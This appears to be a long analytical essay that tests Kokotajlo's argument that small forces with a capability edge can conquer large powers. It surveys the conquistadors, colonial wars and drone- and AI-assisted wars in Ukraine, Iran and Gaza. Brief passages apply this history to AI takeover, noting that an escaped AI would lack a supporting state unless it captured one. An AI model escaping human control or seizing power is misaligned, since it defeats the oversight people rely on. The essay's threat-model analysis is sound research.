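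Moctezuma was less naive than the traditional story suggests. Historians now doubt that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods. He had the coast watched from 1517, and his painters recorded how many men, horses and boats Cortés had. According to Kirkus Reviews, Restall sees him as a shrewd strategist who hoped to use the Spaniards to strengthen his own rule. Townsend suggests that he avoided battle near the capital because he knew he couldn't win quickly, and heavy losses would have encouraged his subjects to revolt.

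Moctezuma knew much less about the Spaniards than they could learn about him. His advisers had no record of Europe, while Aztec treasures were on show in Brussels, where the German artist Albrecht Dürer admired them in the summer of 1520, a year before the conquest was complete. In Peru, Pizarro had Cortés's example to follow and reportedly asked him for advice, while the Incas seem to have known nothing about the fall of Mexico.

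This supports Kokotajlo's view that experience mattered. It is weaker evidence that the conquistadors were unusually cunning, because a clever ruler can make a bad decision when he lacks information that his opponent has. The distinction matters for AI because nobody has experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for a lack of experience, but the conquests provide no test of that.

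### Who kept the conquests

The men who carried out the conquests soon lost control of the lands they had taken. The Spanish crown removed Cortés from the government of Mexico within a few years and later sent a viceroy to rule it. In Peru, Pizarro fought a war against his former partner Diego de Almagro, whose supporters murdered Pizarro in 1541. His brother Gonzalo then rebelled against the crown, which defeated and executed him in 1548.

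Kokotajlo describes these as conquests by private adventurers, and Spain itself did send few soldiers. But the Spanish crown, a large state with ships, officials and a claim on the settlers' loyalty, held the colonies for nearly 300 years. An adventurer could seize an empire and still lose it to a stronger power on his own side. An AI system that had escaped human control would have no such state supporting it unless it captured one.

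Spain kept control partly by leaving native nobles in charge of towns and taking over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Epidemics also continued to weaken possible rebels. Twentieth-century occupiers didn't have these advantages to the same degree, so Spain's long success doesn't show that small forces are good at holding territory.

### Expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. He argues that the Aztecs and Incas were the two largest empires in the Americas, that both fell, and that the conquistadors had few failures. When someone at his talk asked about failed conquistadors, he answered that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved.

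Many expeditions failed, including some that involved the same people. Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, sailed from Spain in 1527 to conquer Florida. According to *The Conquest of Tenochtitlàn*, a textbook from Central New Mexico Community College, four of his roughly 500 Spaniards survived. Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, a judge who had reported on the smallpox in Mexico, founded a settlement on the Atlantic coast in 1526. According to a Macmillan textbook, sickness and hostile neighbours soon destroyed it.

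| Expedition | Spanish force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés, Mexico, 1519–21 | About 500 at landing, 900 at the final siege | Aztec empire fell |
| Pizarro, Peru, from 1532 | 168 at Cajamarca | Inca empire fell, with resistance until 1572 |
| Ponce de León, Florida, 1521 | About 200 | Calusa warriors fatally wounded him, and the rest left |
| Narváez, Florida, 1527–28 | About 500 at departure | Four survivors |
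| De Soto, southeastern North America, 1539–43 | More than 600 | De Soto died, and about half his men reached Mexico |

Hernando de Soto is the most telling of these cases because he had every advantage on Kokotajlo's list. He had been one of Pizarro's captains at Cajamarca, so he knew how to take a ruler hostage, and he did so repeatedly in North America. He also had horses, armour and more men than Cortés landed with, but he never found the second Peru he was looking for.

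Bad luck and hunger ruined some of these expeditions, and several never found a rich state to attack. But *The Western Invasion*, a reference article on the Florida expeditions, attributes their failure to opposition from peoples such as the Timucua, Calusa and Apalachee. According to EBSCO, Spaniards in Yucatán tried to repeat Cortés's success by conquering the Maya, who had help from a shipwrecked Spaniard, Gonzalo Guerrero. The Maya had many small states and no emperor to capture. Spain took about 20 years to subdue the north of the peninsula, and the last independent Maya kingdom, farther south, held out until 1697.

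The historian Alistair Hennessy notes that, in general, the centralised farming empires fell quickly, while nomadic hunters and forest peoples remained unconquered for centuries. Kokotajlo is therefore right that the two great conquests weren't just luck. But all these expeditions had similar weapons, so weapons alone can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. The target's political structure seems to explain much of the difference.

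The Mapuche of southern Chile are the clearest comparison. The Spaniards attacked them with horses, steel, gunpowder and thousands of native auxiliaries, according to Disi Pavlic's *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited*. Epidemics killed up to 80 percent of the Mapuche. The Spaniards won most of the early fighting, founded towns and forced tens of thousands of people to work in gold mines.

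The Mapuche then learned to avoid the kind of battle they kept losing. In December 1598 about 150 warriors found the governor, Martín García de Loyola, camped at Curalaba with more than 40 officers and no sentry. They attacked at night and killed him. He too was experienced, having captured the last Inca ruler as a young officer in 1572. A general uprising followed, and Spain lost more than half its settlements in Chile and eventually accepted a frontier on the Bío-Bío River.

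Disi Pavlic attributes this outcome to the Mapuche's change of tactics and to cultural differences that left the Spaniards unable to tell friends from enemies. Lyall and Wilson found a similar lack of information in mechanised armies. The lack of a central ruler must have helped the Mapuche too, but it can't be the whole explanation, because most other peoples without one did not hold out. Chile was also poor and remote, and Spain might have tried harder if the Mapuche's land had held silver like Potosí's.

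Disease, steel, horses and local allies were all present in Chile, but they weren't enough for Spain to conquer the Mapuche. The Mapuche stayed independent until 1883, when the armies of Chile and Argentina conquered them with the help of repeating rifles, railways and the telegraph.

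## Colonial wars after industrialisation

The rifles and railways that ended Mapuche independence were products of the Industrial Revolution, which gave Europeans and their descendants a far larger lead than Cortés had. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the historian Daniel Headrick (2010) cites an estimate that Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914, apparently counting former colonies such as the United States. If a large enough edge decides conflicts, we should see that in the wars of this period.

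### Steamboats, quinine and rifles

Headrick thinks the older European advantage in weapons, tactics and organisation had reached its limits by the early nineteenth century. Britain lost a war in Afghanistan, France conquered Algeria only with great difficulty, and expeditions into sub-Saharan Africa kept failing. New technology then removed several obstacles at once.

Sailing ships could seldom fight their way up a river, but steam gunboats could carry heavy guns far inland. In 1842 a British fleet with steamers went up the Yangtze and blocked the canal that carried grain to Beijing, and China soon made peace. *Imperialism and War Technology*, a summary of an article Headrick published in 1979, calls the steamboat a major factor in the British victory.

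Steamboats were much less useful in Africa, where malaria and other diseases often killed more than half the Europeans on early expeditions. Saylor Academy's *Facilitating Imperialism through Advanced Technologies* notes that steamboats performed well there in the 1830s, but most of the British aboard soon died. Quinine, a drug made from tree bark, reduced these deaths. In 1854 the crew of the steamer *Pleiad* took it daily and spent about four months on the Niger without a death, decades before anyone knew that mosquitoes carried malaria.

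Guns improved more slowly at first. Until the 1830s British soldiers used a musket much like the one their army had carried in 1704. It fired two or three shots a minute and was inaccurate beyond about 100 metres. Rifling, a set of spiral grooves inside the barrel, made bullets spin and fly straighter. Breech-loading rifles, which load from the rear, let a soldier fire about ten shots a minute and reload while lying down. The Maxim machine gun of 1884 used its own recoil to reload and could fire about 500 rounds a minute.

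### Omdurman, 1898

The Mahdist state in Sudan began by beating better-armed opponents. Followers of Muhammad Ahmad, a religious leader who called himself the Mahdi, destroyed an Egyptian army under a British officer in 1883. They took Khartoum in 1885, two days before a British relief expedition arrived.

Britain returned in 1896 under Herbert Kitchener, who advanced for more than two years and built a railway across the desert to carry supplies and dismantled gunboats. On 2 September 1898 he met the army of the Mahdi's successor, the Khalifa Abdallahi, at Omdurman. Kitchener had 8,200 British soldiers and 17,600 Egyptians and Sudanese, with modern rifles, artillery and Maxim guns. The Khalifa had between 35,000 and 50,000 men. Most carried spears and swords, though thousands had rifles, many captured from the Egyptians.

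The Mahdists charged across an open plain in daylight. Kitchener's artillery began hitting them from almost three kilometres away, and the main charge never reached his line. About 12,000 Mahdists died, compared with 48 on Kitchener's side, a ratio of 250 to one.

The Khalifa made this ratio worse by attacking in daylight. Some of his commanders had wanted to attack at night, when the defenders couldn't have aimed at such long range. About 400 British cavalrymen charged what looked like a small group and found more than 2,000 men hidden in a dry watercourse. Twenty-one of the cavalrymen died, over 40 percent of the deaths on Kitchener's side. As at 73 Easting, better weapons had more effect against exposed troops. But Kitchener had secure supplies and gunboats, so better tactics might have raised his losses without saving the Mahdist state.

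The Khalifa escaped and fought once more, in November 1899. He and hundreds of his followers died, while the Anglo-Egyptian force lost three men. Britain then governed Sudan, nominally together with Egypt, until 1956. A capability edge helped Britain win the battles, achieve its aims and keep control for more than half a century.

### Isandlwana, 1879

Britain invaded the Zulu kingdom in January 1879. The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, camped below a hill called Isandlwana without digging trenches or drawing his wagons into a defensive circle. Before dawn on 22 January he took about half his troops to look for the Zulu army, which was hiding in a valley a few kilometres from the camp.

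About 20,000 Zulus attacked the 1,750 people left in the British camp, roughly half of them Africans serving with the British. The British infantry had breech-loading rifles and two field guns. The Zulus had spears and a large number of old muskets. Rifle fire held up the Zulu centre, but the defenders had formed a long, thin line well in front of the tents, and Zulu regiments ran around both ends of it. More than 1,300 of the defenders died, along with at least 1,000 Zulus. Historians still disagree about whether the riflemen also ran short of ammunition.

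The fighting at Rorke's Drift, about 15 kilometres away, suggests that position mattered more than the number of rifles. That afternoon and night, 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus attacked about 150 soldiers. The soldiers had the same rifles as the British troops at Isandlwana but stood behind walls of grain sacks and biscuit boxes. They held out and lost 17 men. Lanchester's square law doesn't fit such a fight, because the walls let only a few Zulus reach a defender at once.

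The victory at Isandlwana didn't save the Zulu kingdom. The British government hadn't wanted the war, but after the defeat it sent thousands of reinforcements. In July about 5,000 soldiers marched on the royal capital, Ulundi, in a hollow square with artillery and two Gatling guns, an early type of machine gun. They defeated 15,000 or more Zulus and lost about a dozen men. Britain exiled King Cetshwayo and divided his kingdom among 13 chiefs, then annexed it in 1887.

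### Adwa, 1896

Italy claimed a protectorate over Ethiopia based on a treaty whose Italian and Amharic texts differed. Emperor Menelik II rejected the claim. He had spent years buying modern rifles and artillery from European dealers and governments, including Italy's.

By 1896 the Ethiopian emperor Menelik II could bring about 100,000 soldiers to Adwa, in northern Ethiopia, most of them with firearms, and about 40 pieces of artillery. The Italian general Oreste Baratieri had 17,700 men, a large minority of them Eritreans, and 56 guns. He sent them forward at night through mountains for which he had only a bad sketch map. One brigade went to the wrong hill, far ahead of the rest, which let the Ethiopians defeat the Italian brigades separately. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence that October.

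| Battle | European-led force | Opposing force | Deaths, European-led side | Deaths, opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isandlwana, 1879 | About 1,750 | About 20,000 | Over 1,300 | At least 1,000 |
| Adwa, 1896 | About 17,700 | About 100,000 | About 6,000 | About 4,000 to 7,000 |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 25,800 | 35,000 to 50,000 | 48 | About 12,000 |

In *Networks of Domination* (2014), the political scientist Paul MacDonald uses Adwa as evidence against the view that superior arms explain European conquests. In a debate on the book, *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 6* (McAllister, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015), Peter Liberman called Adwa an exception that proves the rule, because Menelik had an unusually large stock of modern rifles.

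Liberman is right about the weapons. Italy was far more industrialised than Ethiopia, but its army at Adwa was only slightly better equipped and was outnumbered more than five to one. Ethiopia's rifles alone wouldn't have been enough, though. The Italians had hoped that Ethiopia's regional lords would desert Menelik, but most of them fought for him.

### How weapons reached the weaker side

Modern weapons spread unevenly. According to *Imperialism and War Technology*, Europeans took great care to keep the new guns from Africans and Asians, many of whom were already familiar with firearms. In 1890 European governments agreed to restrict sales of modern rifles across most of sub-Saharan Africa. Menelik could still get modern rifles because he had something to sell, a route to the coast, and suppliers in France and Russia, whose governments were glad to obstruct Italy.

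To use modern weapons effectively, armies also needed training and a steady supply of guns and ammunition. The Zulus captured about 1,000 breech-loaders at Isandlwana, but they had little practice with them and tended to shoot too high. Samori Touré, who ruled a West African empire, trained riflemen and had smiths who copied French repeating rifles by hand. He resisted France for about 16 years but could never make enough guns and cartridges, and the French captured him in 1898.

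The Boers of southern Africa, descended mainly from Dutch settlers, had modern rifles and the skill to use them. In the war of 1899–1902, Britain had to send around 450,000 troops against fewer than 90,000 Boers, and won only after burning farms and putting civilians in camps. Britain relied on superior numbers much more against the Boers, whose rifles were similar to its own, than it had at Omdurman.

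Headrick sees this as part of a general pattern in which, by about 1900, non-Western peoples were acquiring the weapons and learning the tactics that had worked against them for a generation. Aircraft then seemed likely to restore the European lead. In 1935 Italy invaded Ethiopia again, this time with hundreds of aircraft and poison gas. Menelik's rifles had closed the earlier gap in weapons, but they were no protection against aircraft and gas, which Ethiopia could neither match nor buy. Italy occupied the country until 1941.

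### How large a gap was large enough

By 1914 Ethiopia and Liberia were the only independent states in Africa. Liberman points out that nearly half of the conquests outside the core of the international system since 1815 took place in the 1880s and 1890s, just after modern rifles appeared and before they had spread. He finds it hard to imagine a change in social conditions that could explain such a sudden increase.

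This is the best support in colonial history for the threshold version of the claim. Machine guns and breech-loaders were enough to win most open battles against spears, and a defeat like Isandlwana usually only delayed the outcome. The timing isn't conclusive, though, because European governments' motives changed too. They were racing one another for territory in the 1880s, and some of the conquests may have resulted from that new rivalry rather than from better weapons. Three famous battles are also weak evidence about the typical case, since MacDonald, in *Civilized Barbarism*, counts 193 colonial wars between 1816 and 2003.

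The industrial powers had far more resources as well as better weapons. Britain lost an army at Isandlwana and sent a larger one within months. A contender with the same rifles but no way to replace its losses might have lost the war in that one battle. The record therefore can't show how large a technological lead would have been enough without industry and reserves behind it.

### Indian soldiers and British rule

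Britain made its largest conquest before most of these inventions. Between the 1750s and 1840s the East India Company, a trading company with its own army, took control of most of India. Headrick looked for a technological explanation, found it inadequate, and attributes the conquest to tactics and organisation instead.

At Assaye in 1803 the Company fought the Marathas, who had more than 100 cannon and over 10,000 infantry trained by European officers. Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington, attacked with a much smaller army, most of it Indian. He won, but more than 1,500 of his men were killed or wounded, around a third of those who fought. The battle was far less one-sided than Omdurman because both sides had muskets and good artillery.

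The East India Company's advantage came largely from money and the loyalty it bought. Taxes from Bengal and loans from Indian bankers let it pay its soldiers regularly, while many Indian rulers fell behind on their soldiers' pay. During the war of 1803 it also offered pensions to British officers who left Maratha service, and several left. By 1857 its Indian troops outnumbered its British ones by at least five to one.

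An army of this kind can turn on its employer. In 1857 most of the Company's Bengal army rebelled, partly over rumours that cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat. The rebels had British training and weapons, including artillery. Britain took more than a year to defeat them, using reinforcements from home and Sikh, Gurkha and other Indian soldiers who stayed on its side. Afterwards it raised the proportion of British troops and kept nearly all the artillery in their hands. In 1861 there were still only about 125,000 Britons in India, about one for every 2,000 inhabitants.

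### Local collaborators

MacDonald generalises from cases like this one, arguing that conquest is easiest when the conqueror already has many ties to local elites and those elites have few ties to one another. The conqueror's contacts supply soldiers, food and information, and years of dealings help it tell reliable allies from opportunists. Elites with few ties to one another have trouble organising resistance. MacDonald tests the theory on British conquests in India, southern Africa and Nigeria, and on the American occupation of Iraq.

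His main objection to explanations based on military superiority is that they predict success everywhere, so they can't explain why some conquests were easy and others ruinous. Colonial armies also had less of an edge than their home countries did, because the best regiments and equipment usually stayed in Europe.

The reviewers accepted that collaborators mattered but questioned how. Adria Lawrence suggested that a conqueror could make useful alliances during the war, as Britain seems to have done in South Africa and Nigeria. She also noted that a united elite might arrange a surrender, as France's did in 1940. MacDonald replied that most collaborators in his cases had known the conquerors long before, and that ties matter because they take a long time to build. Liberman thought division among the defenders mattered more than the conqueror's ties, since Britain had few prior ties in the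 Niger Delta but still conquered its divided peoples.

Michael Neiberg offered the Opium Wars as a counterexample, because Britain beat China mainly through better technology and organisation. MacDonald answered that rebellion had weakened the Chinese state, and that European merchants depended on Chinese intermediaries and struggled to get beyond the ports China had opened. The disagreement is easier to settle if one separates winning a war from controlling a country. Gunboats were enough to force a treaty on the Chinese government, but governing China, which Britain never tried to do, would have required far more local help.

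More broadly, Neiberg criticises MacDonald for replacing one cause with another, when weapons and alliances reinforced each other. Omdurman supports this view, since more than two-thirds of Kitchener's soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese, while British industry supplied the Maxim guns.

### How the empires lost control

After 1945 the European powers had bombers, tanks and helicopters, but they lost nearly all their colonies within three decades. Guerrillas could now get automatic rifles about as good as their opponents', an important gain, but few had any aircraft, so the overall gap in capability was still very wide.

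MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, argues that the political setting changed more than the fighting did. Nineteenth-century colonial powers had strong political will, willing collaborators and the freedom to choose their battles. Their successors faced apathetic publics, hostile superpowers and fewer and fewer local allies. He therefore rejects explanations that blame the armies' structure or strategy, including Lyall and Wilson's argument about mechanisation.

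Outside powers had also behaved differently in the nineteenth century. *Contentious colonies* cites MacDonald's finding that European states generally avoided helping guerrillas fighting a rival empire, because they all regarded colonial rule as legitimate. Menelik's French and Russian rifles show that this restraint had limits, at least when the recipient was a recognised ruler with an army.

The Dutch war in Indonesia shows how little a military victory could achieve by the late 1940s. In December 1948 Dutch troops captured the Indonesian republic's capital and most of its leaders in a few days. But guerrillas kept fighting, the United States threatened to cut off aid, and the Netherlands gave up nearly all of the colony a year later. Pizarro, who did not depend on foreign aid, gained far more from capturing Atahualpa.

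Britain relied on Indians to rule India, but after the war its officials doubted that Indian soldiers and police would put down a large revolt. Sailors of the Royal Indian Navy mutinied in February 1946. Britain, heavily in debt, left in August 1947. It had much better weapons than in 1857, but this time too few Indians were willing to use them on its behalf.

The colonial wars show that superior weapons can produce lasting control. Before 1914, great powers won most of their wars against guerrillas too, so Europeans didn't win only because their opponents charged machine guns. *Imperialism and War Technology* notes, though, that some early guerrillas, and groups that briefly obtained European weapons, were remarkably hard to defeat. The methods that later exhausted France and the United States therefore already existed, but the people using them usually had no foreign sponsor, and many of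 their neighbours were willing to work for the empire.

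## Wars fought with drones and AI-assisted targeting

Modern rifles took decades to spread from European armies to their opponents, but cheap drones spread within a few years. Ukraine makes four million a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000, according to *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay by the defence analyst Paul Scharre. He argues that the United States is losing the technological lead it has relied on since the Cold War, because it can't keep drones or AI models to itself.

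If he is right, large capability edges may become rarer, but they could still be decisive where they exist. The two sides in Ukraine have similar technology, whereas one side was far ahead in the recent wars in Iran and Gaza.

### Biddle's verdict on Ukraine in 2023

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In *Back In the Trenches*, Biddle (2023) compared the war's losses and advances with those of the world wars. He disagreed with the many commentators who thought by then that drones, satellites and precision missiles had transformed warfare.

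Russia and Ukraine did not lose tanks at unprecedented rates, which suggests that the new weapons had not made tanks obsolete. Each country had lost at least half the tanks it started with, but in 1943 Germany lost 113 percent of the number it had at the start of that year, and Britain lost nearly all of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918.

Large advances were still possible despite the new weapons. Russia seized more than 100,000 square kilometres in the first weeks of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In September 2022 Ukraine retook about 6,000 square kilometres around Kharkiv, mostly within days, but it gained very little in the south in the summer of 2023. Both armies had much the same technology throughout, so something other than technology must explain most of the difference between these results.

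Biddle's explanation was how each side defended. The Russians held their territory around Kharkiv thinly, but in the south they had built positions many kilometres deep, with minefields and reserves. *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*, a notice from SIWPS, his institute at Columbia University, summarises a later essay in which he calls the southern positions an orthodox defence in depth, a kind that attackers have always found hard to break.

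He concluded that armies had adapted quickly enough to keep the new tools' net effect small. In *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), a shorter version of the argument, he accepted that the American military would have to keep adapting but saw little case for transforming it dramatically.

However, loss rates can stay the same even when weapons have become deadlier, if soldiers spread out and hide much more than before. The army then takes less ground. Biddle also wrote before either side was using small explosive drones in the millions.

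### Ukraine since then

Drones now cause most Russian casualties, as artillery once did. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones between January and late October 2026, or about 1,000 a day (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*). ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news agency, gives the same total in *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026). The ministry is counting its own side's successes, so the true figure may be lower.

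Russia's total losses have also risen. Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, reports that October 2026 was Russia's worst month of the war and that Russia lost 2,980 soldiers on 8 November. He links the increase to heavier Russian attacks before peace talks, so it doesn't necessarily mean that drones had become deadlier.

By 2025, drones could watch and strike a zone commonly estimated to extend 15 to 20 kilometres on each side of the front. Vehicles seldom survived long there. Soldiers often walked the last several kilometres to their positions, and attackers crept forward in groups of two or three. Scharre writes that constant observation has made it hard for either army to gather a large force.

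Advances have slowed accordingly. Russia took roughly 4,000 to 5,500 square kilometres a year in 2024 and 2025, less than 1 percent of Ukraine. In November 2026 its troops were still attacking towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, two cities that Russian-backed separatists had held for a few months in 2014.

One of those attacks shows that concealment still gives some protection from drones. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the drones hit 688 Russian soldiers on 12 November and 437 the next day, when the Russians attacked under fog. More Russians than usual were presumably in the open during the attack, so the fog probably hampered the drones more than this drop of about a third suggests.

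This evidence supports Biddle's account of defence more than his account of attack. Soldiers who disperse and hide still survive longer than those who don't, and deep positions still hold. But an attacker using the modern system also has to mass troops at one point and move tanks and infantry together, and both have become far more dangerous. Nobody has yet solved this problem in Ukraine. Armies on the western front faced a similar one in 1915 and needed about three years to solve it.

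The war mostly shows how technology changes conditions for both sides, rather than whether a capability edge decides conflicts. Both armies have enormous numbers of drones, so the drones' deadliness doesn't show what would happen if only one side had them.

### How quickly each side adapts

Neither Russia nor Ukraine has kept a technical lead for long. Early in the war, Ukraine fired American Excalibur shells that steered by satellite signals, but their hit rate reportedly fell from about 70 percent to under 10 percent once Russian jammers adapted. Jamming also cut the radio link between drones and their pilots, so Russian units began using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Many Ukrainian drones can now fly the last few hundred metres to a target on their own, and Ukraine's long-range drones navigate by matching camera images to stored satellite pictures.

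Russia later added jet engines to some of its attack drones, which made them harder to shoot down. By December 2026, Ukraine was shooting down four out of five of these drones, according to Fenbert (2026) in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, still called the remaining fifth "a bloody awful situation" for air defence. A weapon can therefore remain useful even when the other side develops a countermeasure quickly.

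The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that American plans assume a technological lead that may not last through a long war. It argues that if opponents develop countermeasures faster, periods of American superiority will get shorter. Trevor Dupuy thought that technical leads fade as opponents adapt, and the war in Ukraine suggests that they now fade faster. But Russian and Ukrainian engineers are roughly evenly matched, and both sides buy many of their parts from the same Chinese factories, so conditions there are close to ideal for countering new weapons quickly.

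### Iran in June 2025

Iran's opponents had a much larger advantage. The United States spends about $1 trillion a year on its military, and Iran spends less than a hundredth of that, according to The New York Times' *The U.S. Military Was Losing Its Edge. After Iran, Everyone Knows It* (2026). The United States and Israel have stealth aircraft, while Iran still flew American jets bought before its 1979 revolution.

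Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025 and killed several top Iranian commanders on the first day. American bombers and cruise missiles then struck three nuclear sites, one of them deep inside a mountain. Iran shot down no crewed aircraft in 12 days. It launched 588 missiles at Israel and an American base in Qatar, according to Popular Information's *Iran War cost methodology*, and killed around 30 people in Israel.

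The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). President Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the war. In November 2026 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, still didn't know exactly where that plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran had not let inspectors back into any of the bombed sites.

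About 440 kilograms of enriched uranium probably lies buried under three of those sites, according to ABC News' *US goals have shifted after 6 months of Iran war* (2026). Eight months after the strikes, Trump's aides justified a second war by warning that Iran had been weeks away from a bomb. Either they were right and the first campaign had delayed Iran very little, or they were wrong and it had left them unable to tell how dangerous the programme still was.

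### Iran in 2026

The second war began on 28 February 2026, and the main fighting lasted 39 days. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates in *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* that the United States fired 13,629 munitions at more than 13,000 targets. Iran fired more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Thirteen American service members died.

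The bombing quickly weakened Iran's ability to respond. CSIS estimates that Iranian missile and drone attacks fell by 80 to 90 percent after about five days. But The Journal's *US thrashed military targets in Iran, but some capabilities remain* cites independent data in which Iran continued its strikes at a fairly steady pace. Both could be true if Iran attacked just as often with fewer weapons each time. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* similarly describes small attacks continuing after the large early salvos stopped.

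Long War Journal's *How to assess America's 40 days of war against Iran* (2026) compares the American government's aims with the results at the April ceasefire.

| American aim | Result by April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Destroy Iran's missiles | Over 80 percent of missile facilities gone, by the American count, but a third to more than half of the missiles may have survived |
| Destroy its drones | American forces hit every factory making its main attack drone, but up to half the drones may have survived |
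| Destroy its navy | American forces sank 90 percent of the regular fleet, but half the Revolutionary Guard's small attack boats survived |
| Keep it from ever getting a nuclear weapon | Strikes hit nearly 80 percent of the nuclear industry, but Iran kept its enriched uranium |
| End its support for allied militias | No evidence that it stopped |
| Bring about a new government or unconditional surrender | Neither happened |

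Bombing worked best for the aims it could achieve by itself, as Sullivan's distinction between brute force and compliance would predict. Strikes killed many Iranian leaders, but others soon replaced them, and Mojtaba Khamenei succeeded his father as supreme leader. Shuker and Milburn (2026), in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed*, attribute this resilience to Iran's "mosaic defence", a plan from 2005 that lets local commanders keep fighting when they lose contact with their superiors. Some central control seems to have survived too, since Iran hit a petrochemical complex in Saudi Arabia a day after strikes on its own petrochemical plants and called the attack a response.

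Iran's most effective move was to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil had passed. It needed only a few mines, small boats and drones to make the route too dangerous for most shipping. By August, reopening the strait had become one of America's main aims.

Stopping cheap weapons was also expensive. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million, more than 100 times as much as the $35,000 drone it might shoot down. The United States used roughly half its Patriots and at least half its interceptors for THAAD, another missile-defence system, and will need years to replace them. Still, the coalition intercepted up to 90 percent of what Iran fired, and CSIS found little evidence that the rest seriously restricted American operations.

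Shuker and Milburn wrote in July that Iran was dictating the terms of peace, but that claim now looks too strong. A memorandum signed in June had collapsed by August, and the United States turned to economic pressure. Stephen N R (2026) reports in *Trump says US 'kicking the hell out of Iran'* that American warships enforcing a blockade had turned back 163 merchant ships by early December. Iran had reportedly restored only about a third of the gas production it lost to Israeli strikes. Attacks on ships in the strait continued, and neither government showed signs of conceding.

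The United States did not use its full military power against Iran. Experts told the Associated Press that seizing the uranium without Iran's consent would take a large deployment of ground troops, and the administration didn't send one. The war therefore shows what a very large capability edge achieved from the air, for a government unwilling to lose many soldiers. A more determined attacker might have achieved more, but would then have had to control at least part of a country of about 90 million people.

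### AI in the Iran campaign

American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that shows intelligence from many sources on one screen. It now includes large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Scharre thinks the Iran campaign was probably their first significant use on a battlefield. Planners used AI to rank targets and assemble groups of aircraft and weapons to strike them, often with aircraft already in the air.

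The software may help explain how American forces hit 300 to 500 targets a day, but it is hard to say how much without a similar campaign to compare. A lack of targets was mostly not the reason Washington missed some of its aims, and choosing targets faster could not correct its misjudgment of Iran. Two officials familiar with the planning said the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait, although the American military had considered this a key risk for decades.

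### Gaza

On 7 October 2023 the Palestinian group Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. Israel had lined the border with sensors, cameras and remotely controlled guns, and Hamas disabled many of them with cheap drones and sniper fire. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the plan more than a year earlier, but officers judged that Hamas couldn't carry it out.

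Israel then used AI to help choose what to bomb, though many details are in dispute. The army has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to suggest targets, reportedly mostly buildings. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that another system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, and that a person might spend only 20 seconds checking a name before approving a strike. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described its software as a tool for analysts.

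It is clearer that the software sped up the search for targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said it had produced 100 a day during the 2021 fighting, while analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

Israel's stated aims were to destroy Hamas's ability to fight and govern, and to free the hostages. By the time a ceasefire began in October 2025, Israeli forces had killed most of Hamas's senior commanders and held about half of Gaza. Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian deaths, without separating fighters from civilians. The army had rescued eight hostages alive, and far more came home through negotiated exchanges. Hamas still had thousands of armed men, who were back on the streets within days.

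In January 2025, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that Hamas had recruited almost as many fighters as it had lost. If that is right, finding targets faster did not bring Israel much closer to eliminating the group. Israel badly damaged Hamas as an army but had not ended Hamas's rule by the ceasefire.

### Lindsay's argument and the case against it

The political scientist Jon Lindsay expects AI to make people more important in war. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), he and the economist Avi Goldfarb describe AI as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means using known data to fill in missing data. A decision also requires good data, judgement about which outcomes matter, and someone to carry it out. Lindsay and Goldfarb argue that as prediction gets easier, data and judgement become more valuable.

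In Gaza, software might predict from phone records that a man belongs to Hamas. People must still decide whether a police clerk counts as a target, and how many of his neighbours an officer may kill to reach him. On this view, AI should do best at tasks with plentiful data and agreed goals, such as scheduling aircraft repairs, and worst at strategy, because major wars are rare, enemies try to deceive each other, and leaders often disagree about what they want.

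In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay argues that commercial AI works well partly because it operates within stable institutions that have common standards and reliable records. War disrupts these institutions, and the enemy has a strong incentive to corrupt the data.

Other writers expect a deeper change. SCSP, an American group that studies technology and national security, argues in *Offset X Evolved* (2025) that new technologies, combined with new ways of operating, are fundamentally changing the character of war. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects AI to change what determines military power. Scharre predicts swarms of thousands of drones that coordinate with each other and react faster than any human pilot. A commander would give orders to the whole swarm, and armies would have to reorganise around it.

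The two camps partly agree, since Scharre also thinks that methods matter more than having the best equipment. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier but fell behind Japan and the United States before the Second World War, partly because it had put the air force in charge of naval aviation. The camps disagree mainly about how much automation can eventually do without human judgement.

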